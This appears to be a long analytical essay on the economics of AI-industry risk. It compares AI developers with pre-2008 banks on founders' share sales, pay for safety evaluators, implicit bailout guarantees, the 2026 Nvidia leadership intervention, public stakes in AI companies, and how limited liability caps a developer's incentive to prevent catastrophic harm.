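| By mid-November 2027 | The lock-up on Anthropic's founders ends |
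| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher |

People at Anthropic can therefore sell a little now and nearly everything by the end of 2027. If a model built in 2027 did serious damage in 2029, the people who approved it could have sold nearly everything long before. A one-year lock-up still matters more here than it would at a bank. The trader's disaster was unlikely in any single year, so waiting one year would have made little difference to him. If the danger from AI is only two or three years away, a one-year lock-up covers a good part of that time. But that timing comes from forecasts of capability, and the harm could come much later or never.

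So far, Anthropic's founders have kept far more than the executives of Bear Stearns did. Each founder has sold about 1.4 percent of their shares and still holds about $26 billion worth. This is weak evidence of their confidence, because the lock-up stops them from selling more, whereas most bank chief executives in 2007 were free to sell and didn't. The small percentage is also a little misleading, because each founder received $280 million in a single sale, compared with the $388 million James Cayne took out of Bear Stearns over nine years. None of the founders would be poor if Anthropic failed.

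How much do these sales change the incentive? Suppose that releasing a model before its safety tests are finished raises the company's value by a fraction *r*, with a 2 percent chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. (The numbers are invented.) A founder who keeps all her shares gains on average if 0.98(1 + *r*) is greater than 1, so *r* must exceed 2.0 percent. If she can sell 29 percent after the price rises and before the disaster, she gains whenever *r* exceeds 1.4 percent. Now suppose that the company is worth $1.5 trillion and that the disaster would also cost other people $10 trillion. Everyone taken together gains only if *r* exceeds 15.6 percent:

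0.98 × 1.5*r* > 0.02 × (1.5 + 10).

In this example, early sales lower the founder's threshold by about half a percentage point, while the damage to outsiders puts the public's threshold nearly 14 points above hers. Making her hold every share forever would barely narrow that gap. Critics who focus on founders cashing out have identified a real problem, but probably a minor one compared with the harm to outsiders that the share price doesn't reflect.

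### Selling risk and selling software

A deeper difference is that the trader's profit, unlike the AI developer's, was payment for bearing the risk of a huge loss. If the bank had bought matching protection from someone else at a fair price, the profit would have disappeared along with the risk.

Anthropic's customers pay it for working code and useful answers, not for bearing the risk of a catastrophe. That risk comes with the capability that produces the code and answers. If Anthropic found a cheap way to make its models completely safe without making them less useful, its customers would pay as much as before and perhaps more. AI developers resemble early airlines in this respect, since airlines earned their money by carrying passengers and could make flying safer without giving up the fares.

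An AI developer therefore has a reason to pay for safety research that the trader never had. But safety work takes time, and a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers slow for the company and blames partly on stronger competition from OpenAI. Anthropic would also have to keep paying its bills during a delay. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030.

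But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised about $79 billion more in the public offering. It could survive a delay of several months, though its share price might fall sharply.

In some cases removing the risk does remove part of the profit. A model that finds security flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker, and an agent that works for days without supervision is valuable partly because nobody has to watch it. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, Mint reports, so stricter enforcement would cost it something. (Many of these customers were probably other AI companies copying its models' answers.)

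The most serious exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. If he is right, Anthropic's business plan centers on the step that many people fear most, and the airline comparison is much less reassuring.

Where the difference holds, a shared rule would do less harm to the businesses it covers. A rule that made every bank charge a fair price would have ended much of the trader's business, since few customers would have paid it. If every AI developer had to wait six months, each would still have roughly the same rivals and the same product to sell afterwards. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. That position fits the incentive, but it would also suit a company that would rather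 not slow down.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Some people who work on AI risk have proposed paying safety evaluators, the employees who judge whether a model is safe to release, entirely in cash. Evaluators usually receive much of their pay in shares, which will probably fall in value if the company stops releasing models. An evaluator who reports that a model is unsafe may therefore lose a large sum.

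One reply is that colleagues are more likely to believe an evaluator who owns shares. If she recommends stopping a release that would make her rich, they know she means it. They can more easily dismiss a warning from someone with no money at stake. A related reply is that evaluators should be ordinary employees with ordinary pay, because engineers are more likely to listen to someone they see as one of their own.

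Defenders of cash pay answer that a good system for handling risk would not depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much the warning cost her, but a company might not have such a system. The objections to cash, however, apply only to warnings that evaluators actually give. Shares may make a warning more persuasive but also make it less likely that anyone gives one. An evaluator with shares can easily persuade herself that a borderline result is fine, and nobody will ever learn that the shares affected her judgment. Cash therefore seems the better choice, and at least one person who raised these objections reached the same conclusion.

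Another objection is cost, since young companies pay in shares partly to save cash. If a developer has 300 evaluators who each receive $600,000 a year in shares, replacing the shares with cash would cost $180 million a year, or about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The objection is stronger against a broader proposal covering all technical and policy staff. Defining who counts as an evaluator is also hard. Executives often make the final decision, and the founders' existing shares matter far more than anyone's next grant.

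Since Anthropic's listing, its staff can sell shares, so an evaluator could in principle reduce her stake without any change in her contract. But most staff must schedule sales in advance, which stops her from selling quickly after finding a problem, and insider trading law would forbid it anyway. These limits keep her from profiting from a danger that she hides. They also mean that her warning may cut the value of shares she still holds, so if she has a sale scheduled for next month, she has a reason to stay quiet until then. Replacing new share grants with cash would remove this problem for future pay, but not for the shares she already owns.

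Other variants include shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and widely beneficial, and a large prize for evaluators whose warnings prove correct. The prize would suit only people who could afford to work for years without a salary, and a developer that heeded a warning might never find out whether the warning was correct. A simpler option is to use evaluators the developer does not employ. Anthropic has committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company, and their independence will depend largely on who pays them.

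### Trusts, pledges and resignations

AI developers can point to several features that the banks of 2007 lacked. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members are meant to be "financially disinterested" can generally elect a majority of the board. The trustees do not get richer when a model goes on sale, but this arrangement does not change the payoff for founders and staff. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and thezvi concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

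In 2019 OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for those in the first round. The cap changed the payoff only for investors who hoped to make more than that. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the board and has a stake of about 26 percent, so the body that oversees the company also gains when the company's value rises. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI. Having no shares removed his most direct financial motive at the time, but not the attraction of power or fame.

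Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, though Mint notes that the pledge is not binding. Even a founder who honours it in full would keep shares worth about $5 billion at the price of 1 December. The pledge also might not do much to weaken the incentive to raise the share price. A founder who wants to fund medical research gains from a higher price as much as one who wants to spend the money on himself, and may want the money more, because a good cause can always use more. Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. He can't take that money back, so the gift reduces what he personally stands to gain, but it covers only about 2 percent of his listed holding.

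Employees who resign early normally give up their unvested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo also risked his vested shares when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million in shares, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take the shares. His decision is good evidence that some employees care about more than money. But resignations do not change what the remaining employees stand to gain, and they may leave the developer with fewer people who worry about the risks, much as careful traders may leave a bank while lucky ones are promoted.

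Tying pay to safety would change the payoff directly, but there are few examples. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, has made part of its senior executives' pay depend on cybersecurity since 2024. That year its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus after a series of security failures, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay was still $79 million, mostly in shares. A target like this can draw an executive's attention to a problem, but it can do little to offset an incentive many times its size.

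### What users gain

The slogan leaves out the public gains from AI, which could easily be very large. A programmer who finishes a week's work in a day gains far more than she pays for the software. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. In its prospectus, Anthropic cited an estimate that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031 and suggested that this was too low, though a company selling shares has every reason to prefer a high figure.

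Anthropic has also given about 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund that it owns. The fund's stake was worth about $94 billion on 1 December, but the public has no claim on the fund.

Benefits to users can reverse the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose users gain $9 for every dollar the early release adds to the company's value. Society as a whole then gains if *r* exceeds 1.6 percent, but the founder who keeps all her shares still wants *r* to be at least 2.0 percent, so she would be slightly too cautious.

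The only benefits that count in favor of releasing a model before testing is finished are those that users would lose by waiting. If testing takes three months, users wait three months for a better model and can still use the old one. Much of the developer's gain from releasing early may come from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar model from a rival. Those sales raise its share price but give users very little. So the total value of AI to the public, however large, is a poor argument for skipping a particular test.

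## Public rescue of failing companies, in banking and in AI

Executives and founders can escape a loss, and so can lenders if the state pays a failed company's debts. Lenders who expect such a rescue have little reason to stop the company from gambling. Economists call this expectation an implicit guarantee when no law or contract promises the rescue. Large banks had one before 2008. AI developers seem to have at most a weak one, though some US government actions in 2026 could strengthen it.

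### The guarantee as an option

A company is insolvent when its assets are worth less than its debts. A state that covers the gap pays

max(debts − assets, 0),

which is the shortfall if there is one and zero otherwise. A put option pays out in the same way. It is a contract that lets its holder sell something at a fixed price, however far the market price has fallen. The economist Robert Merton used this likeness in 1977 to work out what a loan guarantee is worth. Investors normally pay for a put, but a bank with an implicit guarantee gets one free.

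A hypothetical bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, so its shareholders own 5. It makes a bet that is equally likely to leave it with assets of 110 or 80.

| | Before the bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assets | 100 | 110 | 80 | −5 |
| Lenders receive | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Shareholders keep | 5 | 15 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Public pays | 0 | 0 | 15 | −7.5 |

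The shareholders gain 2.5 on average from a bet that costs the economy 5, because the public loses 7.5.

Without a guarantee, the lenders would get only 80 if the bet failed. If they knew about the bet before lending, they would demand 110 if it succeeded, since they need an average of (110 + 80)/2 = 95 to break even. That would leave the shareholders with nothing in either case, so they would not make the bet. With a guarantee, the lenders get their 95 whatever happens, and a lender who asks for more will lose the business to one who doesn't.

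The lenders do not need to be certain of a rescue. If they think it has an 80 percent chance, they will ask for about 96.7, and the shareholders will still come out ahead. In this example the bet pays whenever lenders think a rescue is more likely than not. A government can therefore subsidise the gamble without promising a rescue, if lenders expect one anyway.

The option is worth more when the outcomes are further apart. If the bet left the bank with 120 or 70, the average would still be 95, but the shareholders would gain 7.5 and the public would lose 12.5. The option is worth less when the owners have more of their own money in the company. With debts of 85, the shareholders would lose 2.5 on the original bet and turn it down. With debts of 20, the guarantee would be worth nothing to them, because even the bad outcome leaves enough to repay the lenders. The amount of owners' money matters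 for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic have raised much of their money by selling shares.

### What the guarantee was worth to banks

Since banks don't pay for an implicit guarantee, economists have to infer its value from other prices. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) used three methods in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014. In one, it compared the interest that large and small banks paid on their bonds, after allowing for differences in risk. In another, it used the two credit ratings that agencies often publish for a bank, one for the bank standing alone and a higher one that assumes government support, and estimated how much interest the higher rating saved.

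The remaining method compared a bank's share price with the price of insurance against its default. A rescue usually protects lenders much better than shareholders, so the share price should still reflect the danger of failure. The IMF used share prices to estimate what the insurance would cost if no rescue were expected, then subtracted the actual price to get the value of the expected rescue.

The IMF estimated that the expectation of public rescue was worth $15 billion to $70 billion a year to the largest US banks around 2012, and $90 billion to $300 billion to those in the euro area. The ranges are wide because different methods give different results, and each method has an obvious weakness. For example, large banks may borrow cheaply because their bonds are easier to trade, not because lenders expect a rescue.

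The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in July 2014 on whether large American banks still had a borrowing advantage. It ran 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013. In 2008 and 2009, every model showed larger banks borrowing more cheaply than smaller ones of similar risk. From 2011 to 2013, more than half of the models showed larger banks paying more to borrow.

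Reforms may explain part of the change. Congress had by then given regulators new powers to close a large bank, and regulators were planning to require loss-absorbing debt, bonds whose holders take losses before taxpayers do. But when the GAO assumed that credit risk had returned to its crisis level, many of its models showed the large banks' advantage coming back. The guarantee is like an option that insures against a crash. It is worth little while a crash looks remote, so a small subsidy in a calm year is poor evidence that the guarantee has gone.

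### What the 2008 rescues cost

Defenders of the 2008 rescues often point out that the banks paid the money back. The US Treasury put about $245 billion into banks under its rescue programme and got back about $275 billion. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew about $190 billion and had paid the Treasury about $300 billion by 2019. On these figures the public made a profit from both.

Deborah Lucas, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a very different total in *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), estimating the direct cost of the American rescues at $498 billion, or about 3.5 percent of a year's national output. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accounted for $311 billion of that. She measured the cost at fair value, meaning what private investors would have charged at the time to take on the same risks. In her account, the large institutions' unsecured lenders, who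 had no claim on any particular asset if the borrower failed, benefited most.

Both totals can be right, because a rescue can earn a profit and still have been a gift when it was made. Suppose the Treasury puts $100 into a failing bank, with a 75 percent chance of getting back $120 and a 25 percent chance of getting nothing. On average it will receive $90, so it has given away at least $10. If the bank recovers, the accounts will show a $20 profit but not the gift. Private investors would also want a higher return for a risk whose losses are worst when the economy is already weak, which makes the gift larger.

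Repayments are the right measure of whether the Treasury lost money. Lucas's measure is better for judging moral hazard, because a bank choosing its risks responds to what the guarantee is worth beforehand. But her figure depends on estimates of risks that were very hard to price in a panic. It also leaves out both the recession and any worse recession the rescues prevented, so it cannot show whether the rescues were a mistake.

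### OpenAI and the "backstop"

The argument about rescuing AI developers became public on 5 November 2025, at a Wall Street Journal conference. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance their chips. She said this would make borrowing cheaper and let companies borrow more against each dollar of their own money. Both effects follow from the option account. Borrowing more also makes the option more valuable, because the guarantor bears more of any loss when owners have less of their own money at stake.

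Within hours Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her use of the word had muddied her point. The next day Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it got things badly wrong. His remark about the government as "insurer of last resort" concerned catastrophes, not OpenAI's debts. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, ruled out a federal bailout, writing that the country had at least five major AI developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

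Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and wrote to Sacks and another White House official that November and to Altman in January 2026. Her office said in *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026) that the White House had not answered. In her letter to Altman, she compared OpenAI's reported loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 with its commitments to spend nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years. She asked when OpenAI would seek a taxpayer bailout and requested an answer by 13 February.

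Warren also cited OpenAI's earlier requests for tax credits and loans for AI infrastructure. These are subsidies, but a tax credit differs from a guarantee. Congress can estimate the cost of a tax credit, and the company gets it whether or not its plans work out. A guarantee seems free until the company fails, and it is worth most to the companies most likely to fail. Warren supports loan guarantees for important industries, as long as taxpayers don't carry the risk while executives and investors collect the profit.

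Critics of a rescue have since tried to commit Congress in advance to refusing one. According to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*, The American Prospect magazine obtained a draft resolution in October 2026 from two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters. The draft would have Congress refuse extra funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies and financial institutions facing collapse because of AI investments, and help the people harmed instead. The two lawmakers had not yet introduced it, but Casar hoped for a vote early in the next Congress, which Democrats will control after winning the November elections.

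The resolution will not be binding even if it passes, and a later Congress could repeal a binding law. A government wants lenders to believe before a crisis that it won't rescue a failing company, but once the crisis comes, a rescue may cost less than letting the failure spread. According to Common Dreams (2026), Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave this reason in 2010 for rescuing the banks. The government rescued AIG a day after letting Lehman fail.

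The most useful part of the draft is its promise to help individuals. A government that can quickly support laid-off workers has less reason to rescue their employer, so lenders may be more likely to believe that it won't.

### The intervention at Nvidia

The most disputed case so far concerns Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use and finances many of the companies that buy them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. By 20 November, Common Dreams reports, Nvidia had lost $1.5 trillion in market value, and other AI shares had fallen with it.

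President Trump argued publicly for Huang's return and joined a board meeting by phone that Sunday. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying that "Jensen is too big to fail". The board reinstated Huang on Monday, although its chairman had ruled this out six days earlier. Nvidia's shares rose about 31 percent that day, adding $952 billion to the company's value. When CNBC asked Trump whether the stock market had influenced him, he replied "Probably so", though he said the long term mattered more (Romm, Ember and Smith, *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go to keep AI booming*).

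By the formula above, this was not a bailout, though Basu (2026), in *Nvidia's one-man board*, called it "a de facto bailout of the AI industry". Nvidia had just reported a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion, its assets far exceeded its debts, and the government paid nothing. *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang*, in The American Conservative, makes the same point about the cost to taxpayers. The 2008 rescues also tended to come with a change of leadership. When General Motors needed more public money, for instance, Barack Obama's government first made the company's chief executive leave (Los Angeles Times, *Trump's Nvidia intervention raises questions about corporate impunity*, 2026).

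The Korea Times' *Chips too big to fail* (2026) nevertheless considers the Nvidia episode much more dangerous than the bank rescues, because the administration used a market panic to impose its will at no apparent cost. The option account provides another reason. A bank rescue mainly protects lenders, and the shareholders in the example still lose their 5 when the bet fails. A government that defends share prices protects shareholders as well. If it guaranteed their 5, the same bet would gain them 5 on average instead of 2.5, and cost the public 10.

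But Trump could help Nvidia's shares with a phone call only because investors were worried about who would run the company. He could not have done much about a shortage of customers. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's bail-out will not be the AI boom's last*, a column from The Economist, notes that the shares soon resumed their fall and that the cost of insuring AI-related bonds kept rising. Lenders did not take Huang's return as a promise to pay anyone's debts. The column suggests that the main lesson for technology bosses who may need a rescue is to make themselves indispensable, for instance by refusing to plan for a successor, whereas a bank that expects a rescue should take more risk.

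The episode weakens Sacks's refusal of a year earlier. He had argued that no single company matters much because others can replace it, but his own government then decided that one executive could not be replaced. During Huang's Senate hearing in December, Trump wrote that he did not want to preside over a "Financial Collapse". Investors trying to guess how Trump would respond to a real AI crash would surely take note.

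### Public shares in AI companies

If the public may have to cover the losses, it could ask for part of the gains. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, relays a Financial Times report that Altman suggested giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Under his proposal, other leading AI developers would contribute the same percentage to a public fund. Altman presented this as the best way to share the gains from AI, but it was unclear whether his rivals would agree.

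Trump has been receptive to the US taking stakes in AI companies. He rejected nationalising AI developers in an interview with TIME, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*, but *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying "I might" about stakes in those two companies. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* reports that after Huang's return, Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia as well.

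The US government already has experience buying stakes in companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals since January 2025 for shares or rights to acquire them, at a total cost of about $30 billion. The largest in the chip industry was an $8.9 billion investment in Intel for 9.9 percent of the company. That stake was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and later fell to about $41 billion, still more than four times what the government paid.

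Intel's board may have had little choice. According to *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), a government lawyer warned Intel's finance chief not to mistake the talks for a negotiation. The warning appears in board papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit. The government had leverage because it had already awarded Intel grants, which it then converted into shares. It has given Nvidia no similar grants, and Reuters reports in *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* that it is unclear how a deal with Nvidia would work.

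A 5 percent stake would be poor payment for a full guarantee. In the bank example, 5 percent of the shares would be worth 0.375 on average, and the guarantee would cost the public 7.5. Altman did not offer the stake as payment for a guarantee, so the comparison is a little unfair to him, but it shows that a small stake would do little to correct the problem of private gains and public losses.

It might also make lenders more confident of a rescue. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are a precedent. They were private companies with a public purpose, and the government did not guarantee their debts. Investors assumed it would pay anyway and lent to them at low interest rates for decades, and in 2008 the investors turned out to be right. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a related worry about Nvidia. Romm and colleagues quote him as saying that companies should get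 money for commercial reasons, not because a politician backs them.

### Who has lent to the AI boom

Whether the government would rescue anyone in an AI crash depends mostly on who has lent the money. Much of the borrowing is done by the data-centre companies that supply AI developers. A developer such as OpenAI promises to rent computing power for several years, and a data-centre company borrows against that promise to buy chips and construct the building. If the developer cannot pay its rent, the data-centre company may be unable to repay its loans.

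*The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, a column by Horowitz on the conservative site Blaze Media, cites an IMF count from October 2026 of fourteen such deals since 2023. They involved roughly $300 billion in share purchases and $650 billion in debt, tied to $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Many of the companies invest in their own customers, so trouble at one can quickly spread to another.

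Nvidia's position resembles AIG's. AIG had guaranteed the CDOs that banks held, and when house prices fell, it owed money on all of them at once. According to Horowitz, Nvidia has promised to cover up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations. It would have to pay if demand for AI collapsed, just as its own sales were falling. But Nvidia is far stronger financially than AIG was. At its recent rate of profit, it could earn $118 billion in less than six months. Its profits would shrink in a crash, but they probably wouldn't disappear.

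Nvidia has also announced a $500 billion scheme with Goldman Sachs, BlackRock and other financial firms to pool loans for chips and sell the debt to pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds. Reporter.gr's *Γιατί Wall Street και Nvidia χρηματοδοτούν την έκρηξη της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report based on the Wall Street Journal's, says that the firms had not yet raised any money when they announced it. Larry Fink, BlackRock's head, recommended the scheme by comparing it to the early days of mortgage-backed securities.

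Loans for chips may be riskier than mortgages were, because a chip loses value as better ones appear, while a house usually doesn't. But pension funds are safer holders of these loans than the banks of 2008, because their members can't all withdraw their savings in one week and cause a run. A pension fund that loses money on data centres will pay somewhat smaller pensions or ask for higher contributions, which is bad for its members but does not stop other companies from borrowing. Losses at banks and heavily indebted investment funds spread much faster.

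So far, lenders to the weaker companies do not seem to expect a rescue. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that rents out Nvidia's chips, owes about $50 billion. Horowitz cites a Reuters report that the cost of insuring $100 of its debt against default had reached $13.14 a year. If lenders recovered 40 percent of their money after a default, that price would imply a chance of default of about 22 percent a year, or somewhat less, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk. CoreWeave pays close to 18 percent on some of its bonds, whereas banks with an implicit guarantee borrowed at unusually low rates.

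CoreWeave's high borrowing rates are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI companies already have the kind of guarantee that banks had. But they do not prove that the state would refuse to rescue an AI company. Lenders may expect it to save the largest companies and let CoreWeave fail, and CoreWeave's rates might be even higher if lenders saw no chance of a rescue.

### Would anyone need to save a failed AI developer?

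Sacks's claim that rivals would replace a failed AI developer is a serious one. When a large bank fails, depositors may lose access to their money, companies may be unable to pay wages, and other banks may fail within days. If OpenAI closed, most of its customers could move to Anthropic or Google with some inconvenience, and a buyer could use its models and chips. AI developers also employ far fewer people than General Motors did in 2009, so a rescue would save fewer jobs.

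OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments is a poor measure of what its failure would cost, because most of that sum is for computing it has yet to receive. If OpenAI closed next year, its suppliers would cancel many of the planned data centres, and lenders' losses would be limited to money already spent, though they could still be very large.

The argument is weaker if several AI developers fail together, which is when the Open Markets Institute expects the industry to ask for public money. A rival with too many data centres of its own cannot take over OpenAI's. But in that case the industry would have built more computing than customers wanted, so there would be little service to save. Pressure for a rescue would come from investors and lenders, and from politicians afraid of a recession.

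That pressure could be intense. Companies linked to AI make up nearly half of the S&P 500's market value by JPMorgan's count, according to Common Dreams. Romm and colleagues report that nearly all of the 19 officials at the Federal Reserve's October meeting raised the possible fallout if AI investments disappointed, and that the officials singled out risks from "complex and opaque financing structures".

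A fall in share prices alone is probably not enough to force a rescue. When the internet boom ended in 2000, American shareholders lost trillions of dollars and hundreds of companies closed. The government did not rescue the industry, and the recession of 2001 was mild. In 2008 the losses fell on banks that had bought nearly all their assets with borrowed money, and the government felt it had to act. AI investment was closer to the internet boom while Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for it out of their profits, but it becomes more like 2008 as companies like CoreWeave borrow to build data centres.

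A government that let a single AI developer fail could defend the decision fairly easily, using an argument Sacks has already made. Emergency lending to credit markets after a general crash seems much more likely than a rescue of one developer, because governments lent this way in both 2008 and 2020. Such lending would help AI developers indirectly by keeping their suppliers in business, and the government would not have to name any developer.

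### Whether an expected rescue would make a catastrophe more likely

Rescuing AI companies might waste a great deal of public money without making AI more dangerous, because investment losses in AI need not come with harm to third parties, although the two occurred together in the 2008 banking crisis. A guarantee encourages AI companies to gamble by building too many data centres, and if the gamble fails, it leaves half-empty buildings and unpaid loans.

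But a guarantee could raise the danger by speeding up development. With cheaper loans, AI developers can buy more computing power and train stronger models sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. The average effect looks modest. If the hope of rescue cut interest rates by 2 percentage points on the $650 billion of debt in the IMF's count, borrowers would save $13 billion a year. Romm and colleagues cite estimates that AI investment could reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. The saving would be about 1 percent of the yearly average of about $1.3 trillion.

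The effect on the weakest borrowers would be much greater. A guarantee that cut CoreWeave's interest rate from 18 percent to 8 percent on all its debt would save it $5 billion a year and might determine whether it could keep building. A rescue during a crash would matter even more, because it could restart an investment race that had been about to slow. People who think AI is advancing dangerously fast therefore have a reason to oppose bailouts even if the Treasury would get all its money back.

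A rescue could also reduce the danger in some cases. An AI developer about to run out of money has little left to lose, and may release a model before it has finished testing it to try to win customers. Public money could remove that pressure, and the government could demand proper testing in return, much as it demanded a new chief executive at General Motors. This would work only if the government cared about the tests when it wrote the terms, and in a panic it would probably care more about the stock market.

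Lenders who expected no rescue would make AI developers a little more careful. Suppose that lenders have $50 billion in a developer and see a 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. They will ask for at most about $500 million a year in extra interest. If the catastrophe would also do $10 trillion of damage to other people, the expected harm to them is $100 billion a year, 200 times as much. Removing the implicit guarantee would restore the $500 million interest charge, but it would not make the developer bear the expected harm to other people.

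Public ownership raises a different concern, that a government will regulate a company less strictly if it owns a stake. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists such conflicts among the questions the OpenAI proposal raises. The direct financial motive would be small. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent would cost a 5 percent owner about $4.3 billion, which is very little to the federal government. The government also taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, so it already has a larger financial interest in a profitable AI developer than a 5 percent stake would give it.

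Politics could matter more than the sums involved. A president who boasts about the government's gains on Intel will not want to explain a loss on OpenAI. Trump's personal finances may matter too, since his Nvidia holdings gained up to $15 million on the day Huang returned. The day after, the attorney general dismissed calls to investigate Huang, and the Los Angeles Times asked whether favoured companies would become immune from regulators in practice. The government owned no shares in Nvidia at the time, so this kind of favour evidently doesn't depend on public ownership.

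There is also some evidence that the government would use its power to press for safety. Avcioglu reports that in June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to its most advanced models to comply with a government order, and restored it only after satisfying officials about safety. In the TIME interview in which Trump considered taking stakes in AI developers, he also threatened penalties for AI agents that go rogue. A government with shares and influence over the board could insist on safety too, and the Intel papers suggest that a company would find it hard to refuse. A public stake gives the government more power inside the company, and the effect on safety depends on what the government wants.

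The rescues most likely to increase the danger may not involve public money. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. Their main example is a bill that would make it easier to build data centres and power lines. Calling that a bailout stretches the word, since faster permits help healthy companies as much as failing ones.

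Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's other example fits better. They write that on 12 November 2026, while investors were selling AI shares, the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The White House called this an overdue update of ageing rules, but they see it as protection for AI developers whose systems are involved in hacks. If they are right, the measure is worse for safety than a cash bailout of the same value, because it reduces what an attack would cost a developer and so weakens its incentive to prevent one, which cash would not do.

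## Who would pay for a catastrophe caused by an AI system

A government rescue mainly protects a failed company's lenders. If an AI system shut down a power grid or helped someone engineer an epidemic, most of the losses would fall on people who had never lent the developer anything. They could seek compensation from the developer, then from insurers, then from the government. In a large enough disaster, the developer and its insurers would soon run out of money, and the government has not promised to compensate the victims, so many of them would go unpaid.

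### What the developer stands to lose

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. The threat of damages beyond what it can pay does not deter it further. The AI policy writer Dean Ball gave the example of someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth only $800 billion. He concluded that a developer has little incentive to prevent such an attack if prevention costs significant money today. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (2026), the blogger Ryan Baker replied that the incentive is large but still too small, and that one can calculate the gap.

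Let *p* be the chance of the disaster, *D* the damage and *V* the value of the company. Limited liability means that the owners cannot lose more than *V*, so

company's expected loss = *p* × min(*V*, *D*)

society's expected loss = *p* × *D*.

If *p* is 1 percent, the company counts 0.01 × $800 billion = $8 billion. Society should count 0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion. The company can ignore the other $42 billion.

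When the damage is smaller than *V*, the two sums are equal and the threat of damages works as it should. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two real disasters for scale. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and by one estimate, the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. An $800 billion company is worth about six times the damage from Katrina but only a twentieth of the cost of the pandemic.

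The missing incentive may reduce spending on safety by less than one would expect, but increase the danger by more. Ryan Baker's model starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $5 trillion attack, and his figures imply that every $20 million spent on safety cuts the risk tenfold. On that curve, a company with $800 billion to lose would stop after spending about $19 million, while the best amount for society would be about $35 million. The company would spend more than half the right amount, but the remaining risk would be about 1 in 92,000 instead of 1 in 576,000, over six times as high. Real safety work surely costs more than this, and its effect on risk may follow a different curve.

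Ball's valuation is out of date. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026, and its share price on 1 December implied a value of about $1.9 trillion. At that value, Anthropic would count $19 billion of the $50 billion. A rising share price therefore gives the owners more reason to be careful, but it helps the victims much less.

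### What the victims could collect

A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Those profits depend on customers who trust the company, staff willing to stay and governments that let it operate. A company that caused a $5 trillion disaster would probably lose all three, and much of *V* would be gone before any victim could claim it.

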